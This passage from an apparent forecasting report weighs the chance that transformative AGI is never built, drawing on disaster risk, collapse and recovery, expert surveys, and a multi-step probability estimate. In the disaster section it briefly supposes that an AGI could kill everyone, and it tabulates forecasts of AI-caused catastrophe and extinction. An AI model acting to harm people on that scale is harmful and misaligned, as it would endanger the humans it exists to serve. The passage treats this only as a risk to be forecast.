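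## Disasters that could end AI development

A large enough disaster could stop AI research whether or not anyone wanted to stop it, by killing the people who do it or wrecking the industries that supply them. But for a disaster to prevent transformative AGI permanently, it has to come before anyone has built transformative AGI, and the survivors must never recover enough to build it later:

P(permanent) = P(disaster comes first) × P(no recovery, given the disaster)

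*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Societies might stay much poorer for centuries and still recover, in which case the collapse would only delay AI development.

A disaster could also end AI development if civilization recovered only partway. A world that got back to the technology of 1900 and stayed there could feed billions of people but couldn't make computer chips.

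### The chance of a disaster

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had very accurate records on short-range questions, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the others' forecasts.

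In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive counted as extinction. The totals below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for single causes come from the institute's later posts with Hadshar and with Williams (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*), and from its own post on nuclear risk. All figures are medians, and the experts in each single-cause row are specialists in that cause.

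| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI row has to be excluded, because an AGI that causes a disaster has already been built. An AGI might kill everyone before companies had put it to wide use. The claim would then be false on a strict reading, but it would make little sense to count that as a failure to build AGI. Some of the risk in that row comes from weaker systems, which could cause a disaster before AGI exists, but most of it probably doesn't. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar describes, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by AI before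 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070.

Superforecasters' estimates for the other causes add up to about a 6% chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates add up to about 12%. For extinction, the sums are 0.09% and 1.6%. Medians don't add up exactly, and the superforecasters' estimates were inconsistent, since their 1% for extinction from any cause is about twice the sum of their figures for the individual causes.

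These forecasts run to 2100, but a catastrophe can only prevent transformative AGI if it happens before someone builds it. A 6% chance over 78 years is about 0.08% a year. At that rate, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is about 1.6% if AGI would otherwise take 20 years, and about 15% if it would take 200. A catastrophe is therefore more likely to prevent AGI if one of the obstacles in the earlier sections causes a long delay.

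### How far to trust the forecasts

Only thirteen nuclear experts answered the questions about nuclear catastrophe, and the 1% estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen comes from only seven people. Williams adds that these seven may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen, in which case some of their 1% belongs in the AI row. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists are unusually worried about extinction.

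The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts who already had a number in mind were probably less affected, but nobody knows by how much.

Nuclear war is the largest risk aside from AI itself, and there is almost no historical data for estimating its likelihood. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, some participants in the forecasting tournament used a base rate of one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others used zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. One team found that such choices could change the forecast tenfold or more.

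In a later study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Their forecast was higher than the later group's 1%, even though it required about 80 times as many deaths and so should be much less likely. The five extra years can't explain the difference, though the two studies asked different people.

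By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, and that accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to views on extinction. So the results don't help us choose between 6% and 12%. But both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. If AI keeps advancing faster than forecasters expect, there is less time for a disaster to come first.

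In the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They warn that even skilled forecasters may have little ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

### Whether anyone would survive

A catastrophe in the tournament's sense might not end AI research. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe in a few years, but the continent's universities, courts and trade carried on. A worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably require much greater loss of life or very severe damage to industry.

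In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and the infrastructure survived. She thinks it would still be very unlikely if 90% died in a nuclear war that also cooled the climate, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. She puts the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

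Her argument starts from leftover supplies. Food stocks and stored goods would keep some survivors alive for between a year and a decade, long enough to learn to farm and fish. Survivors would also be scattered. Suppose 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

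or about one in 3,000. The assumption of independence does a lot of work here, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A lingering pathogen or a long nuclear winter could kill many groups for the same reason. Even a 1% chance of some common cause that kills everyone would make extinction about thirty times as likely as the calculation suggests.

She also considers evidence against her view. The Franklin expedition's well-equipped sailors died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, though Inuit had lived in the same places for generations. Most city dwellers would be similarly unprepared. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them know how to live without industrial food and water systems.

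A small surviving population could grow back quickly by historical standards. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) discusses Rodriguez's finding that as few as 300 people might be enough to restore the population. At 1% growth a year, 800,000 survivors would grow to 8 billion people in about 930 years.

### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

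Survivors could restore the population more easily than the technology. In a second article, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), Rodriguez concludes that they could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She now labels this research outdated.

The usual worry about recovering from a collapse is that survivors would lack the fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of the most accessible coal and oil is gone. That would make a second industrial revolution harder, but not obviously impossible. Proven coal reserves, some of them close to the surface, would still last more than a century at today's rate of use. Survivors could also use charcoal, as Brazilian ironworks still do, and water power, which ran early factories. They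 could salvage a great deal of refined steel, copper and aluminium from the ruins. The longer we burn fossil fuels before a collapse, the harder recovery would be.

Libraries would help survivors rebuild, but less than one might think. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and considers "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge prepared in advance. Survivors might not find the kits or understand them. Denning's point about tacit knowledge is also a stronger argument here than it was against machines. The knowledge needed to make an advanced chip is spread over thousands of specialists who learned much of it from colleagues, so their successors would have to work out many of the details again.

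Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, argues that surviving states would help recovery more than archives would, because individuals lack the resources to rebuild. Without a state that can collect taxes and keep the peace, few people could afford to spend years on research. Nobody can tell whether industrialisation was likely or a fluke, because it has happened independently only once. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution started in Britain and spread before any other society could industrialise on its own.

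Unlike people in eighteenth-century Britain, the survivors would know that engines, vaccines and computers are possible. They would also have a lot of time, since a typical mammal species lasts something like a million years and only about 12,000 years passed between the first farms and the first large data centres. A disaster would end AI development permanently only if every later society failed to restart it, or refused to try, for as long as there are people.

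### A war over Taiwan

Lesser disasters are more likely, and a war over Taiwan is the clearest example of one that would delay AI development. TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia's AI systems and Google's TPUs, mostly in Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance that war derails transformative AGI by 2043. They point out that sanctions following an invasion could stop most of the world's AI chip production even without a wider war. The factories need foreign machines, parts and chemicals, so an invader who captured them intact probably couldn't run them for long.

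Production elsewhere would continue if the fighting didn't spread. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Samsung and Intel can make advanced processors in other countries. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which gives some idea of how long replacement would take. It took about four and a half years to go from the announcement in May 2020 to volume production at the end of 2024. TSMC had experienced engineers from Taiwan and suppliers who were working normally. After a war, builders would be short of both and would have to replace many factories at once. Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for restoring most of the lost capacity.

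AI developers would continue research with the chips they had already bought, but their computing power would no longer grow rapidly. Governments might also take the remaining chips for military AI. According to Hadshar, one team in the tournament noted that war could halt AI progress or speed it up through an arms race. The Second World War, for example, greatly advanced the development of early computers.

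How much such a war matters depends on the date in question. Imagine a forecaster who, if there is no war, gives transformative AGI a 25% chance by 2033, 40% by 2043, 78% by 2090 and 80% by 2100. She then allows for a 30% chance of an early war that delays everything by ten years:

By 2043: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 25% = 35.5%

By 2100: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 78% = 79.4%

With these invented numbers, the war lowers the forecast for 2043 by 4.5 percentage points and the one for 2100 by 0.6. It does not change the chance that transformative AGI is ever built, unless the war turns nuclear, in which case it would belong with the catastrophes above.

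### Multiplying the two probabilities

For the chance that a catastrophe comes before transformative AGI, a reader might use the superforecasters' 6%. This is probably too high if AGI is a few decades away, and also because many catastrophes wouldn't cause a collapse. For the chance that humanity then never recovers, the tournament gives a starting point. Dividing the figures for extinction by those for catastrophe, without AI, gives about 1.5% for superforecasters and 13% for experts. Some survivors might also live on forever without advanced technology, so 5% is a plausible middle value:

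0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3%

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again, since it would probably also rebuild nuclear weapons. The total probability would hardly change if every later attempt carried the same two risks, but it would rise to about 0.6% if each had a 50% chance of ending in collapse.

The chance of no recovery is the less certain of the two inputs. Nobody has observed a global collapse, and 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for studying one. Rodriguez, who may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, calls her work on extinction a first step. If the chance of no recovery were 30%, the chance that a disaster permanently prevents transformative AGI would be 1.8%, about the same as for a ban.

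## Surveys and forecasts

Most AI experts and skilled forecasters think AGI will probably arrive this century, but they see a substantial chance that it won't. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both AI experts and superforecasters.

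The institute also asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, 2050 isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

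The panel includes experts from outside AI research. For a round of questions in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The experts also disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the variation in forecasts came about equally from differences between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. When the median forecast is 80%, some experts may therefore be nearly certain of AGI while others doubt it.

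### How little the figure for 2100 has moved

In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the medians and compares them with a forecast that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, made in January 2023.

| Forecast | Event | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% | 74.8% |
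| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 45.5% | 85.0% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 63% | 81% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | About 40% | 80% |

The tournament figures come from small groups of about 30 superforecasters and no more than 15 experts. Among those who filled in a follow-up survey, the medians for 2100 were almost the same as in the full groups, at 74.9% for superforecasters and 86% for experts.

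Forecasts of the date have changed much more. In October 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave even odds of a strong form of AGI by 2040. By July 2026, the site listed their median date as October 2032. If the doubt about 2100 came mainly from slow progress, four years of fast progress should have reduced it. The tougher definition in the 2026 question may have hidden some of that reduction. But forecasters who mainly worry about bans, disasters or an undiscovered barrier have less reason to change their figure for 2100 when models improve quickly.

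### People who answer "never"

In 2012 and 2013, for their survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 549 people, many of them AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each of the 170 who replied named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked "never". The "never" option let respondents distinguish a very late arrival from no arrival at all, which they couldn't have done if asked only for dates.

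| Probability | Median year | Respondents who ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 (16.5%) |

The 28 people who ticked "never" in the last row thought the probability of such machines would never reach 90%. They therefore gave permanent failure at least a 10% chance, but they didn't all think such machines were impossible. The seven in the middle row gave permanent failure at least a 50% chance, and the two in the first row at least 90%.

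These answers put limits on the average probability of "never". Suppose that the two people in the first row are among the seven in the second, and those seven are among the 28. The lowest possible average is then

(2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.1) / 170 ≈ 4%

For the highest, the other 142 people could each have given "never" as much as 10%:

(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 21 × 0.5 + 142 × 0.1) / 170 ≈ 18%

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so this range doesn't account for disasters. The sample is also old. It probably overrepresents people with strong views in both directions, because many of the people they invited were attending conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI.

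The news site Cybernews asked a blunter question in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9%, or four, of the 103 researchers surveyed, all of whom had worked on AI papers, said AGI can't be built. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The figure also measures how many researchers chose that answer, not how probable they thought it was. If 100 researchers each gave a 10% chance to "never", none of them would choose "cannot be built", because each would think AGI was likely.

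Far more researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI than doubt that AGI can be built. AAAI (2025), the main US professional society for AI research, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

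But people who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI don't necessarily expect a long wait for it. About 66% of the Cybernews respondents said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52.4% said it needs a breakthrough, at least 18% gave both answers. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The AAAI result is therefore evidence that AGI won't come from larger versions of the models of early 2025, but much weaker evidence that it will never come.

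### Tasks and jobs

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has run four since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

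AI Impacts asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

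| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

These dates appear to be in the wrong order. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet it was forecast to come 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. No individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, because AI Impacts asked some participants one question and the rest the other, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

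Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible rather than what companies will actually do, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, though they may have ignored that instruction. They may also think of "every task" in the abstract but picture surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers when asked about "every occupation". And a job may be more than a list of tasks, if part of it is deciding which task to do next. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

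The choice between these questions matters a great deal because transformative AGI includes physical work. If researchers give full automation a 50% chance by 2098, they leave about a 50% chance that it comes later or never, compared with the panel's 20% for AGI that does only non-physical work. Full automation is a stricter standard than transformative AGI, which only has to do nearly all valuable tasks, so the figure for transformative AGI probably lies between the two.

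The tournament's follow-up survey, conducted in the months after October 2022, shows the same pattern. It defined AGI as requiring cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a higher chance, about 21%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

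Another pair of answers in the follow-up is inconsistent. The institute defined "transformative AI" as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and asked for the probability of this by 2070. It also asked the same people for the probability of such growth by 2100, without using that label.

| Growth above 15% in a year | By 2070, labelled "transformative AI" | By 2100, without the label |
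|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts | 16% | 10% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the figure for 2100 can't correctly be lower than the figure for 2070. The label evidently changed how some people thought about the same event. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore mean nothing.

### Questions that assume an arrival

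AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions. It gives some people fixed probabilities and asks for the year by which each will be reached, and it gives others fixed years and asks for the probability by each. Asking for probabilities produces later dates, even though both forms are meant to measure the same beliefs.

To combine the answers, analysts fit a curve to each person's response and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The choice of curve matters especially for permanent failure, because AI Impacts has generally fitted gamma distributions, whose cumulative probability always approaches 100% over time.

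Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 40% chance of being built within 20 years and a 60% chance within 50. Her answers fit a curve that slowly climbs to 100%, but they also fit one that levels off at 70%, leaving a 30% chance that AGI is never built. Fitting a gamma distribution rules out the second curve whatever the data, because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100%. The resulting graphs are useful for comparing dates within the next few decades, but they don't show how likely it is that AGI will ever be built.

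### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on its panel's future votes for subjects vaguer than AGI, such as "rapid AI progress". In 2025 this caused an error in one of its best-known results.

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of that year, that each scenario best matched reality. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, developed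 the objection in detail.

A small example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to. Her average predicted share is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%

but the most likely share is 10%. She could reasonably answer 10% or 28% to the institute's question, and neither is her probability of rapid progress.

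One of the study's authors defended the method, saying it lets the institute reward good forecasts. But by December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The same critic also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even "slow progress" included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. No option described the view of someone who expected AI to stall, and such an ambitious baseline may have made everyone's forecasts more optimistic. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

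The 80% figure for AGI doesn't suffer from the vote-share error, because there the institute asked for a probability, namely that more than half of the panel will agree. But agreement and existence can still come apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 85% chance of existing by 2100. If it exists, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel says it does anyway. She would answer

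0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 79.5%

Both kinds of mistake are plausible. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists, using a looser definition than the panel's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also describes the panel as a three-year project, so anyone answering about 2090 has to imagine a vote that will probably never take place.

### Forecasters' record on AI

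*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
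|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet formally validated |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
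| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast is the worst of these. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem of that kind. A year later, they expected it to take slightly longer than that. The panel's median expert was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

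Forecasters have also had trouble predicting AI progress over much shorter periods. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, meaning that it would succeed at four fifths of software tasks that take a person that long. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR describes making software predictions on January 14 that seemed much too conservative a month later.

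These errors are all in the same direction, but that doesn't mean every forecast about AI is too cautious. Most of them concern mathematics and programming, where exact checks make training easiest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Older forecasts were often too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. One team in the 2022 tournament cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions as a reason for caution.

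The forecasters' record justifies moving expected dates earlier, especially for work done on a computer. That makes an arrival after 2100 less likely. But the record has little bearing on the chance that people stop AI permanently, because nobody has tested forecasters on anything like that.

### What the remaining 20% contains

The panel's 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that exists but most panellists don't recognise, and permanent failure by any of the six routes. The published medians don't show how much of the 20% belongs to each.

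The tournament provides a rough check on the part that comes from hardware. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model, called biological anchors, that uses the brain to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take and when someone could afford it. Her inputs gave about a 78% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2100. When the institute kept her estimate of the computation required but replaced some of her other inputs with superforecasters' predictions, the chance fell to about 61%.

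That leaves 39%, nearly twice the panel's entire 20%, so the two estimates can't both be right if AGI needs as much computation as the model assumes. Cotra expected the model to underestimate the long-run chance of transformative AI, because researchers might well have found a completely different way to build it by 2075. The 39% is also only a chance of delay past 2100, since computers could keep getting cheaper after that.

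Surveys also differ in which reasons AGI might never be built they cover. AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes most disasters and perhaps a worldwide ban. The panel's question has no such condition, so a respondent who fears nuclear war should include that risk in her 20%.

The panel's 80% includes some outcomes in which transformative AGI is not built, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost.

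## Estimates that multiply the steps required

A survey respondent gives one figure for the whole question. Another way to forecast is to list everything that has to happen, estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions.

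### Ten steps to 2043

| Step | Chance | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Much easier problems have taken decades |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
| Factories make cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots are far worse than human bodies |
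| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Factories and power stations take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | People will fear for their jobs and safety |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might warn people to stop |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | China might invade Taiwan |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Engineered diseases are a growing risk |
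| Depression doesn't derail it | 95% | Investment might collapse |

For the first step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at problems that should be far easier than AGI. After a decade of work, programmers still couldn't get a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat. Of 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, 27 had already proved too optimistic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of them.

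The second step requires AGI to learn faster than humans do. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, can't do this any faster than a human chef. People need 20 to 30 years to learn a complex profession, so an AGI that learned at the same pace would miss the deadline. Developers could speed up its learning by building simulations, recording people at work, or having many copies practise at once and share what they learn.

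The third step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at the top of Carlsmith's range, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to match in 2023. Since AGI might need much more or much less than a brain, they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. They then gave chips a 98% chance of becoming at least 10 times as cost-effective, 48% for 100 times, 8% for 1,000 times and 2% for 10,000 times. Each higher level of computation needs the next improvement in chips, so the total is

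0.1 × (98% + 48% + 8% + 2%) ≈ 16%

The 16% comes from a coarse calculation that counts borderline cases as failures, such as an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would cost exactly $25 an hour on chips ten times better. Counting these cases as successes would raise the estimate to about 25%, but there is good reason not to, because the $25 also has to pay for training and robots.

Robots matter because about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour, and few of them work entirely on a computer. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours and may cost $10 an hour, it can cost up to $200,000. Tesla has suggested a price of $20,000 for its own robot, so price is less of a worry than quantity. Doing 800 billion hours of physical work a year, roughly the work of 400 million people, would take

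800 billion / 20,000 = 40 million new robots a year

Tesla took 13 years from its first car to making a million cars in a year.

To estimate the chance of having enough chips and power, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven equally likely requirements, ranging from under 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to over a billion. The world made about two million of the most advanced wafers in 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 98% chance of meeting the smallest requirement and less than 1% of meeting the largest, with an average of 46% across all seven.

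The remaining steps assume that AGI is close, which raises some risks. A country that expects a rival's AGI to ruin its economy has more reason to attack. The paper therefore puts the chance of a severe war at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%.

The ten steps fall into four groups, and the same method gives a very different result for 2100.

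| Group | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Software: algorithms and fast learning | 24% | 85% |
| Hardware: running costs, chips and power | 7% | 74% |
| Robots | 60% | 90% |
| No derailment | 38% | 72% |
| All four | 0.4% | 41% |

Hardware lowers the estimate for 2043 more than any other group of steps. Even if software were certain to succeed and nothing could derail the project, the hardware and robot steps would limit the chance to about 4%.

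Learning speed stops mattering if the deadline is 2100, because an AGI invented in 2060 would have 40 years to practise. Manufacturers would also have decades to expand, and transformative AGI could still arrive by then even if a war delayed it by decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call transformative AGI "rather likely" by 2100, although they put the probability at 41%. The other 59% includes the chance that it arrives after 2100.

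### What has changed since 2023

Most of the technical steps look easier now. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that GPT-4 had little ability to plan, reflect or search, and couldn't learn continuously. Models that reason step by step are much better at planning, reflecting and searching, as Astra's game results show, but they still can't learn continuously. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which weakens one of the essay's main examples, though no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

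Running costs may have changed most. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. One with a trillion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, therefore needs

10¹² × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is well inside the lowest of the ten levels. If the first AGI resembles today's models, the essay's own figures for chips imply a 98% chance that it will be cheap enough, rather than 16%. The 98% is probably too high, because hard jobs can take hours of reasoning by many copies at once. On freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 could still cost more per usable result than a professional.

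Chip production has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been growing by about 50% a year, which they called a "blistering rate". It then rose from about $4 billion a quarter in early 2023 to $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, though higher prices account for some of the increase. Amazon alone planned to spend more than $200 billion in 2026, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had doubted that one company could raise $100 billion for a speculative project.

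An argument from investors has aged badly too. In early 2023 Anthropic was worth about $4 billion. Suppose it had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value of transformative AGI for ten years, and that value was $100 trillion a year:

0.1 × 0.1 × $100 trillion × 10 = $10 trillion

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the enormous gap between the two figures as evidence that informed investors didn't expect transformative AGI by 2043. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may expect only a very profitable software company, but the valuations they accept are no longer much evidence against AGI.

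Regulation is arguably more likely to delay AGI now, because the heads of leading AI companies want laws that would slow development, although the American government has resisted. War is a slightly smaller risk because only about 16 of the original 19.5 years remain before the deadline. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance that war doesn't delay AGI past the deadline rises from 70% to about 75%. The step that requires robots has the least new evidence in its favour.

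A reader might now give 85% to algorithms, 70% to fast learning, 50% to running costs and 75% to production, and leave everything else alone:

0.85 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.38 ≈ 5%

These are rough judgments, but they show how fragile the 0.4% is. Fairly modest changes to four steps multiply it by more than twelve.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example comes from the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each:

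0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Silver rounded this to 2%, and Trump won.

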